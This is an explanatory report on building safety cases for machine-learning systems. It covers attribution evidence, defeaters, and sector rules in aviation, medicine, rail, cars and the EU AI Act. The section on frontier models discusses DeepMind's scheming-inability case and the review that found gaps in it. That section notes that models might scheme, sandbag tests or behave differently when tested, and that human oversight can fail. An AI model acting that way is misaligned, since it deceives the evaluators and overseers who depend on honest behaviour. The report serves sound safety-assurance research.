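A patient who cannot breathe unaided has a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long keeps the patient uncomfortable and at risk of pneumonia. Jia and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, to train a convolutional neural network that uses 25 features to predict whether a patient will be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour.

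The network's AUC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. People can often read those simpler models directly, so the safety case must justify choosing a network that they can't read. Jia and colleagues justify the choice by the network's higher AUC and use attribution to make up for the loss of readability.

They computed DeepLIFT attributions and averaged them over the whole dataset. The table shows the five features with the highest scores and the clinical reason for each.

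| Feature | Why it makes clinical sense |
|---|---|
| Level of sedation | A patient should be cooperative and free of pain before weaning |
| Share of oxygen in the air supplied | It is on a published weaning checklist |
| Ventilator mode | Some modes do not suit a patient who is starting to breathe unaided |
| Peak pressure during a breath | It reflects how hard the ventilator is working |
| Pressure kept in the airways after a breath | It is on the checklist too |

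Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero, as the researchers expected.

In the safety case, this ranking supports the claim "valid clinical association demonstrated", meaning that evidence supports the link between the model's output and the patient's condition. That claim depends on two others. The first is that the attribution method is a reasonable choice, because DeepLIFT copes with saturation and with sudden jumps in the gradient. The second is that clinical evidence supports the ranking, and here Jia and colleagues cite the medical literature and clinicians' opinions. They do not consider the whole case sufficient to justify using the model, and note that regulators will often need clinical trials as well.

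Jia and colleagues also claim that the network's prediction for one patient, a 78-year-old woman, is robust. The network predicted that she should stay on the ventilator, and software searched for altered versions of her record that would reverse this prediction. It found three, and the smallest alteration changed five features. Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change. But the search does not prove that no smaller change would work, so five is only an upper limit on the number needed. They also kept age and gender fixed so that the altered records would be realistic, so this test could not have detected reliance on either.

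### Where the argument can fail

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons only to doubt it. If changing the recorded gender flips a prediction, that rebuts the claim that the model ignores gender. A flaw in the attribution method undercuts the claim, which may still be true.

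The central undercutting defeater in the ventilator argument is that the ranking may not be faithful to this network. Neither of the two supporting claims states that it is. The reasons for choosing DeepLIFT are general, and clinicians can judge only whether a ranking is plausible. In experiments with planted shortcuts, attribution maps also highlighted tags that the model ignored. A tester could address this doubt by changing the highest- and lowest-ranked features in real records and checking that only the changes to the highest-ranked features affect the output.

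The choice of baseline raises another doubt. Jia and colleagues used the lowest value of every feature in the data. This describes a patient who doesn't exist, one who is at once the youngest, the lightest and the most deeply sedated, with the lowest heart rate and blood pressure. If the records store gender as 0 or 1, every patient with a 0 matches the baseline on gender and so gets a gender attribution of zero, even if the network relies on gender. Repeating the analysis with typical patients as the baseline would show how much the ranking depends on this choice.

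Averaging could also have produced the near-zero scores. If gender raises the output by 0.1 for half of the patients and lowers it by 0.1 for the others, the signed average is zero. Even without cancellation, a feature that strongly affects the output for only one patient in fifty has a small average. The developer would need to average the absolute values and report them for each patient group.

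Four of the 25 features are airway pressures, which are likely to be collinear. Retraining the network could therefore change their ranking, for the reasons Caraker and colleagues proved. The claim that one particular pressure ranks fifth might no longer hold, even if the network still uses airway pressure. Scoring the four pressures as a group would avoid this problem.

A clinician also can't tell from an importance ranking whether any feature pushes the prediction the wrong way, as asthma did in the pneumonia model. Plotting the model's output against each feature would reveal such an error.

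The most serious doubt, which would remain even if the ranking were perfectly faithful, is that the network may be detecting that staff have already begun preparing to remove the tube. Staff control the ventilator mode and the level of sedation, and they may adjust both during these preparations. If the labels record when staff removed the tube, the network could score well by detecting those adjustments. All three altered records for the 78-year-old woman have a new ventilator mode and a successful breathing trial, which is a test of whether a patient can manage without help. A clinician would approve of these features, but a model that relies on them may only give doctors information they already have. It would then fail the safety requirement that the prediction be timely. The developer could address this by measuring the network's accuracy on records from before any such preparations.

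### A stronger argument for "does not rely on X"

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the network relies on recorded gender at a rate of at most r. It first has to decide whether r is a share of predictions or of patients. If the network runs every hour, a patient who spends five days on the ventilator gets 120 predictions. A flip rate of 0.1% per prediction would then affect about 11% of such patients at least once, if flips were independent. It is therefore better to count patients than predictions.

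The claim could be that changing the recorded gender alters the recommendation, at any hour of the stay, for at most one patient in a thousand. It would rest on seven smaller claims:

1. Clinicians agree that gender should not affect the recommendation, and the hospital can justify tolerating a rate of one in a thousand.
2. The test overwrites the gender field with every other permitted value and leaves the other 24 features unchanged.
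3. The test patients are a random sample of those the hospital will treat, and none was in the training data.
4. Among 3,000 patients, no change of gender flipped any hourly recommendation, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1%.
5. Each important patient group has its own acceptable bound. For a group of 300 patients with no flips, the bound is 1%.
6. A separate argument covers features that can stand in for gender, such as admission weight.
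7. The hospital will use exactly the network that was tested, and will repeat the test after every update.

The weak points of this argument are easier to check than those of the argument from the ranking. A reviewer can ask how the hospital drew the sample, or which stand-ins it considered. For a hospital's tag on an X-ray, the second claim would also need evidence that the edit changed only the tag.

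### Argument patterns and AMLAS

Engineers often reuse the structure of an argument as a pattern, with blanks for the details of a particular system. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a pattern for the claim that a model is interpretable enough for its intended use. The developer has to show that the explanation uses the right method, reaches the right people at the right time and place, and has a format they can understand. The argument about the method includes the claim that the explanation is suitably faithful to the model, a claim missing from the ventilator case.

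Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another makes the diagnosis from that map. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own procedure. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition, because it is the system's actual structure.

That structure supports a useful claim about reliance, since nothing in the scan can affect the diagnosis unless it affects the map. The structure doesn't show that either network uses the right features. For example, a difference between scanners could distort the map, and the second network could rely on the distortion. A tester could look for such distortion by comparing maps of the same eye from two scanners.

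The University of York's AMLAS process covers a machine-learning component from its requirements to its use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its setting and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Translate these into requirements that a tester can measure on a model.
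3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each decision.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Integrate it into the system and monitor it in use.

Each stage of AMLAS has an argument pattern to fill in, and the completed patterns together form the safety case. Researchers have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment recommendations, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts.

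In AMLAS, developers verify a model with tests and, where possible, formal proof. Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability only in passing, and none of the patterns includes a claim about which inputs the model relies on. Such a claim would be useful in their main example, where a car has to detect stop signs on British roads but the images come from Germany. The developers check the camera's resolution and remove signs that Britain does not use. But Germans drive on the right and the British on the left, so stop signs usually stand on opposite sides of the road in the two countries. A detector that relies partly on a sign's position could do well on German images and still miss signs in Britain.

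A check on reliance fits into the existing stages. Stage 2 could require that detection not depend on which side of the road the sign is on, and stage 3 could require images with signs on both sides. In stage 5, a tester could move the sign within each image and count how often the detector then misses it.

### Sensitivity analysis as counter-evidence

Evidence about reliance can also weaken a safety case by showing that other evidence is less convincing than it looked. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) marks where a safety argument needs a further argument for trusting a step. For a test result, this "confidence argument" has to show that the test images can expose the relevant faults, that they represent real conditions, that the measured score tracks real performance, and that the result extends to untested inputs.

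Burton and colleagues give the example of a network that has to detect pedestrians even when something hides part of the body. They looked inside the network, using 383 street images from Munich, instead of measuring its accuracy on a mixture of partly hidden and fully visible pedestrians, which would be an obvious test. They selected ten internal feature maps that responded mainly to the lower body, then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian. By their measure, the maps were active in 80–85% of cases before the lower half was covered and in 5–25% afterward.

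A single accuracy figure would not have revealed this dependence on the lower body. Burton and colleagues therefore questioned whether the test images could expose faults that occur when particular body parts are hidden. In the terms used above, the analysis undercuts the test result. The researchers measured the activity of the maps, not how often the network missed a covered pedestrian, so the analysis does not show that the detector fails. In one image they print, the network still detects a woman whose lower half is covered. The safety case should therefore include a test that measures how often the network misses pedestrians when their legs are covered, using many images.

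### Defeaters and confidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a method for building safety cases that requires analysts to search for defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the method's three perspectives. In the positive perspective, the developer builds a sound argument and weighs the evidence for it. In the negative perspective, analysts look for defeaters and try to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the defeaters they could not resolve, which someone has to accept explicitly. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), analysts also write counter-cases, arguments against the developer's claims, to reduce confirmation bias.

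To weigh evidence, an analyst asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose clinicians would approve the feature rankings of 90% of sound ventilator networks and 60% of networks that mainly detect the staff's preparations. Their approval then multiplies the odds that the network is sound by only 1.5. Intervention tests can give much stronger evidence. If gender mattered for 1% of patients, the chance of seeing no flips among 3,000 would be less than one in a trillion. If it mattered for one patient in 10,000, the chance would be 74%, so the same result is only weak evidence against reliance that rare.

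A simpler measure of confidence is the number of defeaters resolved out of the number found. If analysts have found seven and resolved five, they write 5|7, which engineers call a Baconian probability. This measure gives all defeaters equal weight, so resolving five trivial ones looks better than resolving the one that matters. For the ventilator network, the possibility that it detects the staff's preparations should count for more than the doubt about the order of the airway pressures.

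Confidence in the overall claim also falls as an argument gains parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues analysed a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. The fragment had seven components, and all of them had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether one multiplies the probabilities (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95) or adds the doubts (7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%).

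The argument about gender also has seven parts, and multiplying 95% confidence in each part gives only 70% for the whole. If one treats the statistical confidence of the flip test as a degree of belief, which is a simplification, raising it to 99.3% takes about 5,000 patients without a flip instead of 3,000. More patients would not help with the claim about stand-ins for gender, because confidence in that claim depends on whether anyone has overlooked a stand-in. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence in claims that depend on judgement. They suggest supporting the same claim with several different arguments, which helps most if the arguments do not share a weak assumption.

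### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have begun to publish safety cases too. Some developers argue that a model cannot cause a particular harm. Others argue that safeguards would control a capable model, or that it can be trusted not to cause harm.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. It then uses behavioural tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

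*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) assesses the case using the Assurance 2.0 framework. It praises the clear structure but finds serious gaps. To show that harm does not require stealth, it cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers consider the test results moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the dangerous abilities in real use.

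The tests measure behaviour, while the safety claim is that certain capabilities are absent. This gap is the main reason for wanting evidence from model internals. A model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging) or rely on signs that it is being tested. The reviewers judge that when a model's workings are hidden, behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. Besides evidence from internals, they ask for more realistic tests, a clear description of the system and its oversight, and evidence about how the developer works.

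Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives internal evidence a smaller role. He would build the safety case from measured failure rates, targeted tests of a model's weaknesses, safeguards during operation and design improvements. He groups heatmaps and similar methods with the targeted tests, where they can help explain why the model failed on an input. But they may not measure anything that leads directly to a failure, so he treats them only as a complement to other evidence. Burton is writing about systems such as pedestrian detectors, whose failures testers can count. Failures are harder to count when they are rare acts of deception by a model that behaves differently in tests.

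Safeguards also have weaknesses. The DeepMind reviewers point out that a model can produce more output than people can check, and that reviewers grow tired or trust the machine too readily. Companies that buy access to a model face a further difficulty, because frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The company could make a better argument for its safeguards if it had a safety case for the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update its model outside the customer's control, in which case the customer's tests of reliance would apply to a model no longer in use.

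Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that both kinds of evidence come too late if developers collect them only before release. They attribute the safety of aircraft to engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than to the absence of crashes in testing. They say a frontier safety case should likewise cover choices about training data and methods, and monitoring after release. They accept that understanding a model's internals could inform a case, but expect formal proof to be difficult for networks this complex.

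The published cases that these critics discuss most closely are not based on model internals. DeepMind's case relies on behavioural tests, threat modelling and the research literature, and the cyber misuse case that Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined is built around capability tests. Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, but they also write that the mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal terms.

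For now, internal evidence is more useful for challenging a frontier safety case than for supporting one. Suppressing a model's representation of being tested could show that its test results are unreliable, but failing to find a representation of deception would only weakly support the case. To rely on such a result, a developer would first have to plant the dangerous capability in other models and measure how often the detection tool misses it.

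## What do standards and regulators ask for?

Most safety standards and regulations require a developer to show that a system performs well enough and has no unintended behaviour, but leave the choice of evidence largely open. Whether anyone checks which inputs a model relies on therefore depends on how developers and assessors interpret these requirements. Laws are binding, technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and guidance sets out what a regulator expects. In standards and guidance, "shall" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

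### Road vehicles

For cars, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a voluntary "publicly available specification" (PAS) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It extends two standards, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but handle some situations badly. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and is changing too quickly, for the specification to set detailed requirements. Developers therefore have to build a safety argument for each project.

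*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the specification's requirements for verification. One is evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A stop-sign detector that relies on a sign's position instead of its shape has an unintended property in the ordinary sense of the words, so evidence about reliance would help meet this requirement. Each test case must also have pass/fail criteria, so a heatmap without a threshold would not qualify.

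The British Standards Institution (BSI) published Hawkins's document as a worked example of applying the specification. In it, a car has to recognise stop signs on British roads, a case that Paterson and colleagues also use. The safety requirements include detecting a sign in 95% of video frames once it is within 80 metres, and placing it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins translates these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The detector has to reach this score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

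The developer trains many candidate networks on images from Germany and chooses the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Separate staff assemble the verification images. They then add increasing amounts of artificial haze, using DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Hawkins does not mention attribution or any other explanation method at any stage. The haze test is still a kind of intervention test, because it changes something that should not matter and records the effect. The same procedure could test for reliance on a sign's position if the list of conditions included the side of the road. But the list covers conditions that make a sign harder to see and omits cues that could help the model guess what the sign is.

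The training data could also contain a shortcut. The developer has too few images with heavy rain, so it uses generative AI to add rain and glare to existing ones, and some of the verification images are synthetic too. If the same software produces the synthetic images for both training and verification, the network could learn to rely on traces that the software leaves in them, and verification would not reveal it.

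Hawkins notes that the example does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, so BSI may consider reliance important even though the example omits it. But Hawkins calls the safety argument "compelling", and a developer who followed the example closely would never examine what the detector relies on.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more explicit. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which it describes as a first set of objectives and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The paper separates the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers need during operations from those that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need. For the second group, it sets three objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval:

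- **EXP-01.** Identify who, apart from end users, needs explanations of the system, and what expertise they have.
- **EXP-02.** Describe what each of these groups needs. The explanations should at least support "strengthening the input-output link", the detection of any bias left in the model and the "absence of unintended behaviours".
- **EXP-03.** Identify and document the methods that meet these needs.

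Evidence about reliance fits EXP-02 well. For EXP-03, EASA mentions saliency maps (heatmaps), local approximation and pictures of a network's internal activity, but calls this material "illustrative". For details, it refers to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). That report came from a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight software, and its disclaimer rules out any expectation about future certification.

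None of the three objectives requires the applicant to show that a method is faithful to the model, or to decide in advance which result would count as a failure. An applicant could satisfy the wording of EXP-03 by documenting that its engineers look at heatmaps, without testing anything.

A later EASA objective, EXP-09, may be more useful for checking reliance. The applicant should record enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs from before an accident. Investigators with these records and the same version of the model could change one input, run the model again and see whether the output changed, though EASA does not ask for this test.

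EASA sets different criteria for explanations to end users, such as how timely and understandable they are. An explanation that a pilot can absorb in a few seconds may be too brief to reveal that the model relies on a shortcut, so developers still need to run their own checks even when an explanation meets these criteria.

EASA is now turning this work into regulation. On 10 November 2025, it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with what it calls "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed framework covers explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas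 of aviation.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and covers advanced automation that may operate with no human present. Checks made before deployment matter more when there is no pilot to notice an odd decision.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions cover how the applicant selected the data, how it verified the model and how it will detect a decline in performance, but not which inputs the model relies on.

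Industry bodies were also still writing a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI, according to MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority. The notice recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training. Evidence about which inputs a model relies on would then stay valid for longer, since retraining can change which of several correlated inputs the model uses.

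### Medicine

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The FDA recommends that developers describe a model's inputs, its features and how they selected them, and report performance for relevant groups of patients. It also warns that a model can learn image features specific to particular scanners or clinics that have little to do with the patient's condition. Zech and colleagues found this problem in chest X-rays. The recommended remedies mainly concern the data and performance tests. A developer could use attribution or edited images to support an application, but the draft does not make either a general condition of approval.

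The claim "valid clinical association demonstrated" in the ventilator safety case comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members are national regulators. Its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software asks for three things:

1. **Valid clinical association.** The software's output has an accepted or well-founded link to the condition it is meant to address.
2. **Analytical validation.** The software processes its input correctly and produces accurate and reliable output.
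3. **Clinical validation.** The output achieves its intended purpose for the target patients.

The first criterion concerns the link between the output and the condition, not between the inputs and the output. A developer can often meet it by citing medical literature or professional guidelines, without inspecting how the model works. Jia and colleagues supported the claim with a ranking of features, which is more than the criterion requires.

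A model that relies on a shortcut, such as hospital tags, could meet all three criteria. The probability of pneumonia is clinically meaningful however the model calculates it, and the model may also appear accurate and useful if the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training data.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires safety cases for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out that neither standard defines how to provide evidence of interpretability in a safety case. The paper proposes that NHS clinical safety officers use the output of explanation methods as structured safety evidence within the existing documents. This would be easy to introduce, but an unfaithful explanation could enter the safety case as evidence unless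 the officer can test it.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has explored the subject in a trial programme. Its *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* defines explainability as the ability to give a clear account of how and why a system reaches its output. By that definition, a plausible account that does not match the model's computation is not enough.

### Railways

Railway companies have so far kept AI out of safety-critical functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a review by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, concludes that existing laws and standards do not give clear guidelines for using AI in such functions.

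Railway standards assign safety functions a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Level 4, which applies to functions such as interlocking (the system that stops signals and points from setting conflicting routes), allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast this with the typical accuracy target for AI models, 80–99%. The two figures have different units, but they are still far apart. A model that makes one decision per second with 99% accuracy is wrong 36 times an hour, although not every error is dangerous.

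Testing alone is not a practical way to show that failures are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100 million hours, a developer would need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of operation without a failure. Evidence about which inputs a model relies on cannot replace those hours, but it can reveal a cause of failure that a practical amount of testing might miss.

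Railway companies use attribution in less critical work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention models that detect trackside signals and classify defects in wheel treads. However, they warn that SHAP may misrepresent a model when its features are correlated. They think the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree. This preference suits railway interlocking, because engineers can write down its rules. It is less helpful for detecting obstacles on the track from camera images, where a small decision tree is unlikely to work.

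They also recommend using a German railway specification from 2025 to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system should work. For one factory system that inspects welds, for example, the domain limits the camera image's brightness, its rotation (to 30 degrees either way) and the shift in the part's position (to 5 millimetres). Such a domain helps in checking what a model relies on because it defines the range of inputs over which the developer claims that a feature does not matter.

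### General standards for AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also write standards that apply across industries. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. It classifies systems by how they use AI and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. Those standards are enough for the simplest class.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe the report as interim guidance until a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is ready. They also explain why ordinary software checks do not transfer well to AI. Engineers usually measure code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. But a neural network runs the same few instructions on every input, and its behaviour depends on the learned weights, so full coverage does not show which features the network uses.

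TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes explanation methods and approaches that "can be used" to meet the needs of different audiences, wording that leaves the choice to the developer, and gives guidance on when they apply. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines terms for AI, describes explainability as the property of expressing "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way humans can understand. Read literally, this definition requires explanations to be faithful as well as understandable, because a factor that did not influence the result does not qualify. It does not require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful.

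### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a binding law that covers many industries. It sets the following requirements for systems that it classifies as high-risk:

- **Article 13** requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- **Article 14** requires people to be able to oversee the system. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" as a possible aid, but does not name any.
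- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- **Annex IV** lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, the "relevance of the different parameters" and test reports.

The phrase in Annex IV comes closest to requiring evidence about reliance, but its meaning is unclear. In machine learning, "parameters" usually means a model's learned weights, of which there may be billions. If the phrase instead means the factors the system uses, a developer could satisfy it with a ranking of features or a written account of the design. Article 15 is a better basis for a check on reliance, because a model that fails when a hospital changes its scanner is not robust. None of these provisions prescribes an attribution method. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues go further than the text when they call explainable AI a "compliance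 necessity".

Most of these obligations do not apply yet, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. For cars, aircraft and trains, the AI Act works mainly through each sector's own legislation, which must take the act's requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is part of that process.

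The details will depend largely on harmonised standards, which a European committee is still writing. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements that the standard covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. The standards will remain voluntary, but many developers will probably treat them as the simplest way to comply. If a standard named an attribution method, that method could become nearly compulsory in practice.

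### The sectors compared

| Sector | Document | Evidence about reliance | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | Could support a required claim | Voluntary, published December 2024 |
| Aviation | EASA concept paper, second issue | Suggested for developers | Non-binding, third issue proposed June 2026 |
| Aviation | NPA 2025-07 | Explainability is in scope | Proposal, awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 |
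| Medicine, US | FDA draft guidance | Optional support for an application | Non-binding, draft of January 2025 |
| Medicine, international | Regulators' forum guidance | Absent from the "clinical association" criterion | Non-binding, published 2017 |
| Medicine, England | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Undefined for AI | Required by the NHS |
| Railways | Safety integrity standards | No clear route for AI | AI not in use for safety-critical functions |
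| EU, several sectors | AI Act | Could support required documentation and robustness | Law, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Should a standard prescribe attribution?

The reasons to prescribe a method are mainly practical. If every developer of X-ray software had to submit the same kind of attribution for the same kinds of image, an assessor could compare products and would learn from experience what a bad result looks like. A developer free to choose can pick the method that gives the cleanest map, or skip the subject, as in the BSI example. Attribution also takes little computation for many models, and researchers have used it to find real shortcuts, such as reliance on the tag in the horse photographs.

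A prescribed attribution method would make a poor test. Its result can depend on the baseline input used for comparison, so the standard would have to specify that too, and a baseline that suits chest X-rays may make no sense for blood results. Developers could also train their models to produce clean maps, which don't highlight a forbidden feature even though the model might still rely on it. Because standards take years to revise, a method could remain compulsory long after researchers had discredited it. The worst outcome would be an assessor accepting a model without further tests because its map was clean.

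Leaving the choice of method entirely to the developer works only if the assessor knows enough to ask which inputs the model relies on and can reject a weak answer. EASA's questions for aviation authorities include what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need. An authority that can run the model on inputs it has altered itself depends much less on the developer's choice of method than one that receives only a report.

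A better rule would prescribe the claim and the standard of proof, and leave the method open. For example, a regulator could require a developer to:

1. list the features that must not affect the output, starting from a minimum list for the sector, such as the hospital and scanner for X-rays or the side of the road for traffic signs;
2. state the range of inputs and the size of change in the output that matters;
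3. report how often changing each feature changes the output, with an upper confidence bound and a limit set in advance;
4. describe how it searched for shortcuts that are not on the list, and how well that search finds planted ones.

Attribution would then be one way to carry out the search in the fourth step. The first three steps would take little work for features that are easy to edit, such as a tag. For features that are hard to edit cleanly, such as a patient's age on an X-ray, the developer would have to justify using weaker evidence, such as results from matched groups of patients.

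This rule would add only a few items to existing documents. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires pass/fail criteria, and EASA's EXP-02 already covers the link between inputs and outputs. Setting the limits would be the hardest part, because a regulator would have to decide how often a hospital tag may change a diagnosis before the model is unfit for use.
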